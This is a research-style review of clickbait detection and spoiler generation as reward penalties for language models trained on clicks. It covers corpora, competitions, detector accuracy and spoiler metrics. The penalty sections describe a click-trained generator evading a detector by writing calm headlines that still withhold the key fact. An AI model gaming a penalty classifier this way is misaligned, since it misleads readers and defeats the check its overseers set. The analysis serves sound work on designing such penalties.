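# Clickbait Detectors and Spoiler Generators as Penalties on Text Generators Trained for Clicks

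## Clickbait, click-trained generators and the idea of a penalty

Clickbait is a headline or post that attracts clicks by withholding or exaggerating what the linked page says. Websites funded by advertising earn more when more people open their pages, so they have an incentive to write it. Language models now write headlines and advertisements too, and some companies tune these models on records of what people clicked, which tends to push the models toward clickbait. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the model's training reward. The penalty can come from a clickbait detector or from a spoiler generator, a model that extracts from the article the answer the headline left out. The remedy works if the generator being trained responds by stating what the page says, but it might instead keep leaving out the same facts in calmer wording.

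### Withholding and exaggeration

A headline withholds when it leaves out the fact that would answer the question it raises, and exaggerates when it overstates a fact. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016), an announcement from Facebook, gives an example of each. "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet…" withholds the name. "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" exaggerates, since apples harm only people who eat too many of them every day. *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (Babu, Liu and Zhang, 2017) reported that Facebook could detect clickbait better by looking for withholding and exaggeration separately than by looking for them together.

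Gossip and sensation are distinct from clickbait. In *You Won't Believe What's in this Paper!*, the linguist Scott (2021) compares clickbait with Daily Mail headlines about celebrities, including one on J. K. Rowling's court victory over a former assistant. That headline is about thirty words long and covers every key detail of the case, including the coffee and toiletries bought on a credit card. It is tabloid writing, but readers can get the story from the headline alone.

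Headlines that withhold information draw clicks by making readers curious. Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, explained curiosity as a kind of deprivation that people feel when they notice a gap in their knowledge. They have to notice it, since most people are ignorant of most things without being curious about them. *The demand for and avoidance of information*, a later paper in the same line, describes the gaps as specific unanswered questions that capture attention. A headline can therefore create the curiosity that the article then satisfies. The curiosity gap is the distance readers feel between what a headline tells them and what it makes them want to know. Loewenstein also noted that curiosity is intense, brief and impulsive, and that satisfying it tends to disappoint. This fits Scott's experience of clicking on "12 Mind-blowing Ways to Eat Polenta" and finding a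 dozen fairly ordinary recipes.

Peter Koechley, a co-founder of the viral-content site Upworthy, stated the trade-off as a rule for headline writers, which Scott quotes: "Too vague, and nobody cares. Too specific, and nobody needs to click."

The usual grammatical tool for opening the gap is forward reference, a word or phrase such as "this" or "what happened next" that points ahead to something only the article contains. Blom and Hansen (2015), in *Click bait: Forward-reference as lure in online news headlines*, mapped the technique in 100,000 headlines from ten Danish news sites and linked its frequent use to commercial and tabloid media. They distinguished eight forms, some conspicuous, such as questions and commands, and others easy to miss, such as a definite article or a general noun like "thing" or "reason" that only the article makes specific.

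### Three headlines for one article

An invented example makes the difference easier to hold on to. Suppose an article reports a study in which a 20-minute walk after dinner lowered blood sugar. Three headlines, also invented, could stand above it:

- Headline A: "A 20-minute walk after dinner lowers blood sugar, study finds"
- Headline B: "You won't BELIEVE what this simple habit does to your blood sugar"
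- Headline C: "The evening habit that researchers say lowers blood sugar"

A is a summary. B and C both withhold the fact that the habit is a walk. C reveals slightly more than B, namely that the habit is an evening one and that researchers support it, but readers of either still have to click to learn what to do. Only B sounds like clickbait, because it uses capitals and a stock formula and exaggerates how astonishing a study of walking could be. C is sober but still relies on forward reference, through a definite article and the general noun "habit".

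Some people would not call C clickbait. In 2014 Ben Smith, then editor-in-chief of BuzzFeed, argued for a narrow definition under which clickbait tricks its readers or breaks its promises, and C does neither. Researchers sometimes ask models for headlines like C. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) contains a prompt for a headline-writing model in which one permitted strategy, "curiosity", is to "withhold a key detail to create curiosity without being misleading", which is close to a description of C.

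The case for counting C as clickbait rests on its effect on people who don't click. In *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, Serra-Garcia (2026) hired 149 freelance writers to summarise research articles on health and climate. Some could earn a $5 tip if a reader answered questions about the research correctly, others if a reader clicked for more. The writers working for clicks included less of the accurate information but added no more false information. Click rates rose from 20 to 25 percent, and the readers who clicked learned more. Readers who saw only the summary scored six or seven percentage points lower on the questions and were more likely to think that doctors officially recommended what the study had only suggested. So an incentive to win clicks can lead writers to withhold information without adding errors, and this harms readers who don't click. Serra-Garcia warns that hired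 professionals may feel less free to distort than people posting on their own accounts, so exaggeration could be more common elsewhere. Results were qualitatively similar when the language model GPT-3.5 wrote summaries with different objectives.

Headlines like C also appear in real news. Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes You CLIC*, asked volunteers to label about 2,900 Croatian news headlines and then looked at the clickbait that language models kept missing. Those headlines had a neutral, serious tone and left out crucial context. One of them reads, in translation, "He didn't need an editor. He knew everything about writing."

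### How a generator learns from clicks

Click-through rate, or CTR, is the number of clicks on a headline divided by the number of times a site showed it. To compare headlines fairly, a publisher runs a headline A/B test, which shows randomly chosen groups of readers different headlines for the same article and compares their click-through rates. Only the headline differs systematically between the groups, so any difference in CTR too large to be luck comes from the wording.

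Upworthy ran these tests in bulk. *LOLA* (2024), a paper on combining language models with content experiments, uses 17,618 of its tests from 2013 to 2015. They include 277 million showings and 3.7 million clicks, a little over one click per hundred showings. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) prints one pair of headlines. "$3 Million Is What It Takes For A State To Legally Kill Someone" drew 19 clicks from 3,017 showings, a CTR of 0.63 percent. The other headline said that the execution of innocent people was reason enough to end the death penalty, then added "But This?" It drew 26 clicks from 2,974 showings, or 0.87 percent. The winning headline withholds information with a textbook forward reference. However, luck could easily produce its seven-click margin, so learning from such tests takes thousands of them.

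A click-trained generator is a language model tuned to write texts that get more predicted or measured clicks. The two common tuning methods both start from pairs like Sudhir's, with a winner and a loser for the same article.

One way goes through a reward model, a second model that gives any headline a number, r. Suppose B beat A in a test. The reward model treats the chance of that result as

P(B beats A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)),

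where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the scores until the observed winners become as probable as possible across all the pairs. The generator then writes headlines for many articles, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring headlines more probable next time. A further term in the objective charges the generator for straying from the reference model, the version of itself from before click training. Without that charge the generator could wander off into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate.

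The other way is direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It works on the pairs directly, by reducing this loss:

−log σ( β [ log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ] )

π(w) is the probability that the generator gives to the winning headline, and π_ref(w) is the probability that the reference model gives it. The loser is l, and β sets how closely training keeps the generator to the reference model. The loss falls when the winner's probability rises and the loser's falls, relative to the reference model. If B won, training makes B more likely and A less likely. The formula does not take into account whether B won because of the capitals or because of the missing fact.

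Meta has used the reward-model route on a large scale. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the past click-through rates (CTR) of Facebook ads to suggest new versions of an advertiser's text. In a ten-week test with 34,849 advertisers in early 2024, advertisers with the click-trained model got a CTR 6.7 percent higher than those with a model that had only learned to imitate good ads, roughly 3.3 percent against 3.1. The training also tended to make the model's ads too long, so the team subtracted a penalty for length from its reward.

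DPO on live click data is also used commercially, though the data can be unreliable. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, first trained a model for product titles on 50,000 pairs from live tests, but its titles beat the human-written ones only 42.1 percent of the time. They attributed this to pairs from products that few shoppers had seen. A model trained on pairs with at most 100 views picked the true winner in 52.3 percent of cases, barely above chance, compared with 57.6 percent for one trained on pairs with more than 500 views. They then found better candidate titles and gave more weight to pairs with a large gain in CTR and to pairs whose order held up in a parallel control group. The system has run on a large online shopping platform since late 2024, with a CTR 1.11 percent above that of the human-written titles.

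Neither of these systems wrote news headlines. Models trained on headline tests have clearly drifted toward clickbait. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, a study of fine-tuning on 23,437 tested headlines, standard training raised the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7 percent to 43.7 percent. Such a word count detects headlines that sound like B but would miss an increase in headlines like C.

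### Subtracting a penalty

Meta's charge for length is already an instance of the general idea. If training on clicks alone pushes a generator toward something unwanted, measure the unwanted thing and make it expensive:

reward = predicted clicks − penalty weight × clickbait measure

When the weight is zero, this is ordinary click training. As the weight grows, a headline needs more predicted clicks to offset the same amount of clickbait.

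Marketing researchers Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan applied the same construction to political polarization in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025). When they used DPO to make New York Times articles more engaging, the rewritten articles also became more politically polarizing. They then trained a model on a weighted combination of higher engagement and lower polarization, which raised engagement without a significant rise in polarization. The model did this by changing features that affect polarization a lot and engagement little, such as provocative language. That is a good outcome if the aim was to remove provocative language. It also illustrates how a model trained on both a reward and a penalty gives up whatever lowers the penalty most for the least loss of reward.

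Clickbait has two candidate measures. The older one is the score from a clickbait detector, a classifier or regression model that learns from human labels and rates a text from 0 (not clickbait) to 1 (heavy clickbait). The score can be part of the reward during training, or it can guide a trained model's word choice as it writes, as in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026). The other measure uses a spoiler, a short text, copied or written from the article, that answers the question a headline raises. A spoiler generator produces it from the headline and the article, and the penalty depends on how much information the spoiler adds to the headline. The penalty weight is λ for the detector's score and μ for the spoiler measure.

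The two measures could disagree on the invented example. The spoiler for both B and C is "a 20-minute walk after dinner", while A has nothing to spoil. A good spoiler measure should therefore penalize B and C about equally. A detector that has learned mostly from capitals and stock phrases would penalize B heavily and C little or not at all. Under such a detector, a generator that moves from B to C avoids most of its penalty but keeps the curiosity gap and any clicks the gap brings. This is called evasion, meaning that the clickbait score falls while the headline withholds the same information as before. The term doesn't imply that the model intends to evade, since training favours whichever text earns the higher reward. The question is then whether a penalty moves a generator from B to A or from B to C.

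## What human clickbait labels measure, and how well detectors predict them

Whether a detector would penalize headline C depends largely on its training labels. The standard English labels come from the Webis Clickbait Corpus 2017, which contains 38,517 tweets from news publishers, with human ratings of how strongly each tweet baits readers. *Te Ahorré Un Click* (2025), a paper on clickbait in Spanish news, ranks it as the most important dataset in the field, partly because its wide use makes researchers' results comparable.

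### The Webis corpora

The corpus comes from Webis, a research group at several German universities, whose dataset page dates the tweets to between November 2016 and June 2017. Potthast, Gollub and colleagues (2018), in *Crowdsourcing a Large Corpus of Clickbait on Twitter*, give a narrower window, from 1 December 2016 to 30 April 2017. They recorded tweets from 27 of the most retweeted English-language news publishers, ranging from the New York Times, CNN and the BBC to BuzzFeed and Breitbart. They had aimed for 30 but used the wrong account names for three. They kept tweets with exactly one link and no video, provided they could archive the linked article. That left 459,541 tweets, from which they sampled at most ten per publisher per day. The daily cap and the five-month collection period kept the corpus from being dominated by the busiest accounts or any one news story.

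The earlier, smaller Webis Clickbait Corpus 2016 has 2,992 tweets from 20 publishers. The tweets all come from a single week, so a detector trained on them could treat that week's topics as signs of clickbait.

Five workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rated each tweet in the 2017 corpus on a four-point scale: not clickbaiting (0), slightly (0.33), considerably (0.66) and heavily (1). The instructions quoted everyday definitions of clickbait from Facebook, Wikipedia and HuffPoSpoilers and showed two examples each of clickbait and ordinary tweets. After pilot studies, the team also warned workers not to mistake gossip for clickbait and told them to look at the attached images, which many had overlooked. Workers rated a list of ten tweets for one cent each. The team included tweets with known answers as checks and rejected 35.9 percent of the submitted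 work.

Even so, the workers often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.21 on the four-point scale and rose to 0.36 when the team merged the two lower ratings into "not clickbait" and the two upper ones into "clickbait". Trained annotators had reached 0.35 on the 2016 corpus, so the disagreement is due more to the difficulty of the question than to careless workers. By majority vote, 9,276 of the tweets, or 24 percent, are clickbait. BuzzFeed and Breitbart posted markedly more of it than the other publishers, and television networks were among those that posted least.

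### The Clickbait Challenge 2017

The same group used the corpus to run a competition. Entrants received 19,538 labelled tweets for training, and the organisers kept the other 18,979 on a private server so that nobody could tune a system to the test answers. Potthast, Gollub and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Clickbait Challenge 2017* that they asked for a number instead of a yes or no because every post with a link baits clicks to some extent, and readers differ on when the baiting becomes excessive or deceptive. The number rates how heavily a post uses clickbait techniques, so the organisers did not have to settle where clickbait begins. The scale hardly reduced agreement in a pilot, where raters agreed with the majority 85 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question and 84 percent of the time when the team converted their four-point ratings to yes or no afterwards.

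A graded score also suits a penalty, because the penalty shrinks when a generator makes a headline slightly less baiting. With a yes-or-no label, the penalty stays the same until the headline no longer counts as clickbait.

The organisers ranked detectors by mean squared error (MSE). For each tweet, they took the difference between the detector's score and the average of the five human ratings and squared it. They then averaged the squares over all the tweets. Here is the calculation for the three blood-sugar headlines, with invented ratings and scores:

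| Headline | Five human ratings | Average | Detector's score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (summary) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| B (loud, withholds) | 0.66, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| C (sober, withholds) | 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.053 |

The mean squared error is 0.021, which is lower than any on the official leaderboard described below, yet this detector gives C the same score as A. A detector can therefore have a low average error and still consistently miss headlines that people find only slightly baiting.

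A hundred teams registered and 13 submitted a working detector. A dummy model that gives every tweet the average score has an MSE of 0.0735, and five of the 13 did worse. The organisers' baseline, a version of their 2016 detector adapted to predict a number, reached 0.044, and six teams beat it. The winner, by Yiwei Zhou, reached 0.033, so its typical error (the square root of the MSE) was about 0.18, or roughly half a step on the rating scale.

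Zhou's detector was a recurrent neural network, which processes a text word by word, with an attention mechanism that gives some words more weight than others. It read only the tweet's text. Two detectors shared second place at 0.036. One also read only the tweet, while the other, an ensemble of simpler models, used the article's title, keywords and paragraphs as well. Several weaker entries compared the tweet with the article or analysed its image. The article helped surprisingly little, given that nobody can measure what a tweet withholds without knowing what the article contains. The methods of 2017 may have been bad at the comparison, but the result also fits the idea that the workers were mostly rating the wording.

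The organisers also converted the scores to yes or no and calculated precision, the share of flagged tweets that were clickbait, and recall, the share of clickbait tweets that the detector flagged. Zhou's detector had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.65. Its F1, which combines the two, was 0.68. Its accuracy was 86 percent, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right 76 percent of the time on this data. One entry had an accuracy of 76 percent while finding only about one in a hundred clickbait tweets.

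Indurthi, Syed and colleagues (2020) improved on these scores in *Predicting Clickbait Strength in Online Social Media*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on 160 gigabytes of text, and fed its representation of each tweet into a second regression model. Their MSE of 0.0242 and F1 of 0.741 on the hidden test set put them at the top of the challenge's leaderboard in November 2019. Larger versions of the model did no better on their validation data, probably because there were too few labelled tweets. In 2025 *Te Ahorré Un Click* still listed 0.74 as the best F1 on this corpus. At that level, about a quarter of the flagged tweets are false alarms, and the detector misses about a quarter of the clickbait. Some of that error must come from the labels, given how often the workers disagreed.

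### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly compare detectors trained on thousands of labelled headlines with general language models that are given only a prompt. The prompt includes either a handful of labelled examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot).

*Click it or Leave it* (Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues, 2026) pooled the Webis tweets with about 53,000 news headlines and drew a sample that was half clickbait. Its best detector uses XGBoost, a decision-tree method, to classify each text from 15 hand-made measures, such as counts of pronouns and superlatives, and an embedding, a list of numbers with which a language model represents the text's meaning. The detector scored an F1 of 0.909, compared with 0.864 without the measures, but the embedding's size also differed between the two versions, so the measures may not account for the whole gain.

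*Acting Flatterers via LLMs Sycophancy* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that exploits a known fault of language models, their tendency to argue for whatever the user seems to believe. GPT-4o first rates a headline's credibility from 0 to 100. It then writes one argument for the headline and one against it, and rates the headline again in light of each. If an argument doesn't move the rating far enough in the intended direction, GPT-4o writes an explanation of the failure and a new argument. Three copies of BERT, a small language model, process the headline and the two arguments, and a classifier trained on human labels decides whether the headline is clickbait. Replacing the one-sided arguments with reasoning that matched the correct label lowered accuracy on one dataset from 94.5 to 91.4 percent.

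For Croatian, Anđelić and colleagues fine-tuned BERTić, a model pre-trained on South Slavic languages, and compared it with four prompted models. The table compares the three studies.

| Test data | Trained on labels | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled English headlines and tweets | F1 0.91 (embedding plus 15 measures) | F1 0.84 (Gemini 3 Flash, few-shot) |
| Croatian headlines | F1 0.78 (BERTić) | F1 0.73 (Mistral 7B, few-shot) |
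| Three small English sets | Accuracy 88.0, 83.2 and 60.5% (BERT alone); 94.5, 87.5 and 73.8% (opposing arguments) | Accuracy 89.1, 85.8 and 65.5% (GPT-4o, few-shot) |

The best detector in each row was trained on labels, but the margin varies, and few-shot GPT-4o beat an ordinary fine-tuned BERT on all three small English sets, which have only 800 to 2,400 training headlines each. Prompted models are also sensitive to the prompt. In the Croatian study, GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 0.68 when the English prompt contained only examples and 0.30 when it contained a definition and a list of typical features. Newer models have since overtaken all the prompted models in these tests, so these figures are not an upper limit for prompting. On Spanish tweets, *Fing-Udelar-Students Participation in TA1C at IberLEF 2025* (Díaz Cerecetto and Paiva, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.805, averaged over clickbait and non-clickbait,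 for fine-tuned BERT models, which placed fourth in a shared task.

A detector that also named the tactic behind each headline would let a penalty treat withheld information separately from sensational wording. Nofar, Portal and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution*, built a dataset for training such detectors. They listed ten tactics, including the curiosity gap, exaggeration, ambiguous references and unfinished narratives, and had GPT-4o rewrite real, non-clickbait news headlines using one or more of them. They then trained one BERT model to detect the rewritten headlines and another to name the tactics.

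The BERT detector reached an F1 of 0.91, against 0.40 to 0.47 for prompted GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, the published accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if clickbait made up about half of BERT's test headlines and about 11 to 16 percent of the prompted models' test headlines. Precision and therefore F1 fall when clickbait is rarer, so the F1 scores aren't comparable. Recall doesn't depend on the share of clickbait, and BERT's was still clearly higher, at 0.93 against 0.53 to 0.60. BERT also had an advantage, because the same model generated its training and test headlines.

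The tactic labels are also flawed, because they record what the researchers told GPT-4o to do. One original headline reported that Meta's AI spending plans had caused a slump in its share price. The "curiosity gap" version asks why Meta's huge AI bet sent its stock tumbling overnight, so a reader still learns that the stock fell and that AI spending was the cause. A model trained on such labels may learn to recognise the phrasing of a curiosity gap in headlines that withhold almost nothing.

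### Why a high score may not carry over to other headlines

Detectors had already reached F1 scores near 0.95 on other datasets before the 2017 challenge. Potthast and colleagues, in their paper on the corpus, attribute these scores to how researchers collected the headlines. Some took clickbait from sites known for it, such as Upworthy and ViralNova, and ordinary headlines from respectable newspapers, then had volunteers confirm the labels. The volunteers agreed almost perfectly, with kappas of about 0.8. One of the researchers, Amol Agrawal, took his headlines from Reddit forums that had already sorted them, and he attributed the agreement to these well-defined categories. A detector trained on such data can succeed by recognising a publisher's house style or its usual topics. *Te Ahorré Un Click* makes the same criticism, that models can separate the two classes in these datasets by features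 unrelated to clickbait.

Recent scores are hard to compare with the 0.74 on the Webis test set. The pooled data of Michaluk and colleagues include 32,000 headlines from BuzzFeed, Upworthy, ViralNova and similar outlets. Half of their balanced sample is clickbait, compared with a quarter of the Webis tweets. Both differences make a high F1 easier to reach.

Training a detector on one corpus and testing it on another would show directly whether it works beyond the corpus it was trained on. Michaluk and colleagues mixed their corpora before splitting them into training and test sets, and Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on each of their three corpora separately, so neither study did this. The closest evidence comes from a ready-made RoBERTa detector that Michaluk and colleagues ran on their test set. It had an F1 of 0.842, against 0.909 for their own model, but its training data may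 have included some of the same headlines. The 2017 challenge also offers weak evidence, since one of the two runners-up tried to improve his detector with extra data of his own and gained nothing.

Clickbait cues differ between datasets, which suggests that detectors would transfer poorly. Numbers are a mark of clickbait in English because of headlines like "15 ways to...", but in the Croatian corpus they were 1.3 times as common in ordinary headlines. *ClickGuard* (April 2026), a paper on a detector, found many question marks and exclamation marks in the clickbait of two of its datasets, while in the third the main signs were the numbers of characters and words. (*ClickGuard* labels the third dataset as the Webis 2017 corpus, but it contains 22,033 posts, 71 percent of them clickbait, and names publishers such as National Geographic and The Hindu that aren't among the 27.) If a generator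 writes in a style unlike the detector's training data, the meaning of its scores would therefore be uncertain.

### What the label records

Annotators have no agreed definition of clickbait to follow. IberLEF (2025), the evaluation campaign that hosted the Spanish task, notes that some definitions depend on whether the article fails to deliver what the headline promises, and others on sensational content.

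Potthast and colleagues considered defining clickbait as whatever results from optimising posts for clicks, whatever an author writes to lure people regardless of interest, whatever manipulates readers into clicking, or whatever readers perceive as bait. They chose the last definition because they could ask readers what they perceive, whereas proving a journalist's intent is close to impossible. They acknowledged that labels based on perception miss clickbait that works on readers without their consciously noticing it.

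That fairly describes headline C at its most effective. The definition based on optimising for clicks best fits a click-trained generator, but the labels don't measure it. They record how a tweet looked to paid workers who saw it in a list, on one platform, during one winter and spring. The scale also treats partial withholding mildly. Potthast and colleagues say that a post that conveys the idea of the article may not count as clickbait, even when a more informative wording exists.

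Giving the detector the article doesn't by itself solve this. In *Prompt-tuning for Clickbait Detection via Text Summarization*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use one model to summarise the article, because a headline of fewer than 20 words is hard to compare with a text dozens of times longer. A second model reads the headline with the summary and fills in a blank with a word that classifies the headline as clickbait or not. Such a detector has the information needed to notice that a headline leaves out the main fact, but if it learns from ratings of how posts look, training will push it to predict those ratings.

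### Cues, and the treatment of plain withholding

Surface features alone predict the labels well. Michaluk and colleagues reach an F1 of 0.821 with 15 such measures and no embeddings, about the same as few-shot GPT-4o-mini. They single out second-person pronouns, superlatives, numerals and attention-seeking punctuation. *Clickbait detection* (2026), which presents a fast headline-only detector, also treats stylistic cues as essential.

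Michaluk and colleagues call their measures "informativeness" measures, but most of them are counts of words and characters. They also define a curiosity score, which shows how far such a count can be from a curiosity gap:

curiosity = √[ (second-person pronouns + 2 × superlatives + speculative words + bait words) / 4 ], with a maximum of 1

Headline B contains "you" and "your", so it scores at least √(2/4), or 0.71. Headline C has no second-person pronoun, no superlative and no speculative word such as "may", so it scores 0, the same as summary A, unless one of its words is on the list of bait words.

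Some cues are more closely related to withholding. In the Croatian headlines, Anđelić and colleagues found determiners (words like "this") 2.3 times as often in clickbait as in other headlines, and pronouns 1.9 times as often. Proper nouns were 1.5 times as common in the ordinary headlines. A writer who withholds a name usually replaces it with a pronoun or a vague noun, so these counts give some indirect evidence of withholding. But a headline can contain a proper noun and still withhold the main fact, as in "The evening habit that Harvard researchers say lowers blood sugar," which doesn't say that the habit is walking.

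Human annotators can recognise when a plainly worded headline withholds information, even without seeing the article. Another of the sober Croatian headlines that the volunteers marked as clickbait and the prompted models missed reads, in translation, "Son on the HDZ's list, father on the election commission". It concerns a political party and leaves out who the two men are. The models also wrongly marked "Sensation: Niko Kovač new Bayern coach" as clickbait, although it gives the whole story. Both errors would be expected if the models classified headlines by tone. The fine-tuned BERTić did better overall, but its predictions were also uncertain for a group of short, direct headlines that mostly lacked the classic markers of clickbait.

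The Webis ratings are less consistent on this point, judging by a few tweets that Indurthi and colleagues print with their scores. "What's happening with Bitcoin and where it's heading next" uses everyday words and reveals none of its news, yet the workers gave it only 0.13. "5 things to know about the GOP health care plan's score" is just as calm and got the maximum of 1. The list formula seems to have made the difference. Their detector gave the two tweets 0.58 and 0.52. It also gave 0.52 to a tweet that begins "This animated map shows", which the workers had rated 0.07. "This" refers to a map in the tweet, but a model that reads only text has no access to it. The researchers chose most of these tweets as examples of bad predictions, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

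However, RoBERTa can also give high scores to headlines without capitals or exclamation marks. "Five ways to store your bike in style" got 0.73 from both the workers and the model. In a diagram of the method, the tweet "These are fastest ways to make friends, according to one scientist" scores 0.88, and its wording is similar to headline C's. A fine-tuned detector can thus penalize some headlines that calmly withhold information, at least when a list or a pointing word such as "these" signals the withholding. Headline C has neither, only the less conspicuous forward reference of "the" and "habit".

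## What spoilers measure, and how well they can be generated

The website Lifehacker tweeted a link to an article with the words "How to keep your workout clothes from stinking". *SemEval-2023 Task 5* (Fröbe, Gollub and colleagues, 2023) uses the tweet as an example of clickbait spoiling, the task of producing spoilers for clickbait posts. The spoiler here is the one-word answer "washing", which appears in the article's eighth paragraph and would easily have fitted into the tweet.

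A spoiler depends on the article as well as the headline, so it can reveal an omission that the headline's wording doesn't show. The Spanish task at IberLEF includes a tweet about a Russian model who had called Putin a psychopath and was found dead in a suitcase after a year missing. The tweet is full of facts and has no stock phrases, but it omits that her ex-boyfriend had confessed to killing her out of jealousy and over money, and had denied any link to her politics. Readers who see only the tweet may well suspect the Kremlin. The organisers count it as clickbait because they follow Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025), who define clickbait as the deliberate omission of information to make readers curious and treat sensationalism separately. Headline C is also clickbait by that definition.

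### The Webis Clickbait Spoiling Corpus 2022

Most work on English-language spoilers relies on the 5,000 clickbait posts and their spoilers that Hagen, Fröbe and colleagues published in *Clickbait Spoiling via Question Answering and Passage Retrieval* (2022). They collected 5,555 posts from five accounts on Twitter, Reddit and Facebook whose operators already spoiled clickbait for other readers, such as r/savedyouaclick and @HuffPoSpoilers. They reviewed each post by hand and removed jokes and posts with dead links, which left 4,204. The other 796 are tweets from the 2017 Webis corpus with an average clickbait rating of at least 0.8, for which they found the spoilers themselves.

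An annotator then corrected the spoilers, made them as short as possible and marked where each one stands in the article. The team also removed advertisements and links from the article texts by hand, because no automatic tool did this reliably. The annotation took about 560 hours. During the work they found that spoilers come in three types:

| Type | Posts | Average length | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
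| Phrase: a word or short phrase | 2,125 (42.5%) | 3 words | How to keep workout clothes from stinking: "washing" |
| Passage: one or a few sentences | 1,999 (40%) | 24 words | How safe New York's water fountains are: all eight that a newspaper tested met the state's guidelines |
| Multipart: several separate pieces of the article | 876 (17.5%) | 34 words | Five foods a nutritionist avoids: added sugar, fried foods, high-glycemic carbohydrates, alcohol, nitrates |

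The corpus isn't a representative sample of headlines that withhold information. The account operators picked posts worth making fun of, and Hagen and colleagues suspect that they preferred posts that were easy to spoil, which would explain why the multipart type is the rarest. The cutoff of 0.8 also excludes every tweet that raters found only slightly baiting. Headline C, with its invented average rating of 0.33, could not have come from the 2017 corpus, although a spoiler account might have picked it.

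### Finding the answer in the article

Hagen and colleagues treated the post as a question and the article as the text that contains the answer. Their question-answering models score each word in the article on how likely it is to begin the answer and how likely it is to end it, then return the stretch of text with the best pair of scores. These models are extractive, meaning they can only copy from the article.

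The researchers first trained these models on SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, and then on the spoiler corpus. In a pilot study, RoBERTa-large scored 84 out of 100 on phrase spoilers after both steps, 70 with the spoiler data alone and 65 with SQuAD alone. The researchers also tried search methods that rank the article's paragraphs by relevance to the post. These did much worse, even on passage spoilers, where the researchers had expected them to do well.

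To score a spoiler, researchers compare it with the reference, the spoiler in the corpus. They use three measures, each running from 0 to 1 or, in some papers, from 0 to 100:

- BLEU-4 counts how many runs of one to four words the two texts share.
- METEOR compares single words, and takes into account both what the new spoiler adds and what it misses.
- BERTScore compares words by their embeddings, so a synonym can count as a match.

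None of them checks whether the spoiler answers the reader's question. Suppose the reference for headlines B and C is "taking a 20-minute walk after dinner", and a model returns "taking a 20-minute walk before dinner". That is wrong, but it shares five of six single words with the reference, three of five pairs, two of four triples and one of three runs of four words (counting "20-minute" as one word). BLEU-4 is the geometric mean of these shares when the two texts are equally long:

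(5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^(1/4) ≈ 0.54

"Walking for 20 minutes once you've eaten" is a correct answer, but it shares no exact word with the reference and scores 0.

To measure how often such mistakes happen, Hagen and colleagues checked by hand the machine-made spoilers for 1,000 posts, half with phrase spoilers and half with passage spoilers. They looked for the BLEU-4 score above which a spoiler was almost certainly right. For phrases they chose 50 percent. At that threshold, only 2 wrong spoilers out of 500 passed, while 27 correct ones failed. The wrong walking spoiler would pass, but errors like it are evidently rare. For passages, even a threshold of 10 percent rejected 44 correct spoilers. Because these thresholds mostly err by rejecting correct spoilers, estimates based on them are somewhat too low.

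By those estimates, the best model, DeBERTa-large, found the right phrase in about 60 to 70 percent of the test posts. The best models found the right passage in only 35 to 41 percent. Hagen and colleagues left multipart spoilers for later, since a model that copies one stretch of text can't return a spoiler with several separate parts, such as a list of five foods.

They also tested whether predicting the spoiler type first, then using a model trained only on that type, improves results. On phrase and passage posts together, a single DeBERTa model for both types got 46 to 50 percent right. Separate models would have got 50 to 55 percent if the type were always identified correctly. With a real classifier, which confused phrases and passages a fifth of the time, the advantage disappeared.

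### SemEval-2023 Task 5

The same research group then ran a competition on the corpus at SemEval, a yearly series of contests in language processing. In the first of two subtasks, entrants predicted whether a post needed a phrase, a passage or several parts as its spoiler. In the second, they produced the spoiler, given the post, the article and the correct spoiler type. Fröbe and colleagues report that 83 teams registered and 30 took part, 25 in the first subtask and 17 in the second.

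Teams made almost no progress on the first subtask. The organisers' RoBERTa classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.74, which is the average of its hit rates on the three types. Only one team beat it, by a difference in the third decimal place.

In the second subtask six teams beat the baseline. The table gives the best result for each type, with the team's name:

| Type | Best team | BLEU-4 | METEOR | BERTScore | Baseline BLEU-4 |
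|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | Gallagher | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Passage | Sabrina Spellman | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Multipart | John King | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| All posts | John King | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.40 |

The BERTScores are high, but they hardly separate good spoilers from useless ones. One entry with a BLEU-4 of 0.00 still had a BERTScore of 0.83.

The John King team, the overall winner, ran five models and returned the spoiler that needed the fewest edits to turn it into the others, a kind of majority vote. The models generate their answers word by word, so they can join pieces from different parts of the article, which explains the team's large lead on multipart spoilers, where the runner-up reached only 0.30. Sabrina Spellman, the runner-up overall, gave a DeBERTa model extra training on Huffington Post articles, in which it filled gaps with passages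 the team had cut out and found lists in the text. The team then trained a separate model for each spoiler type. Gallagher had the best phrase spoilers with T5-Large, a single model that also generates its answers word by word.

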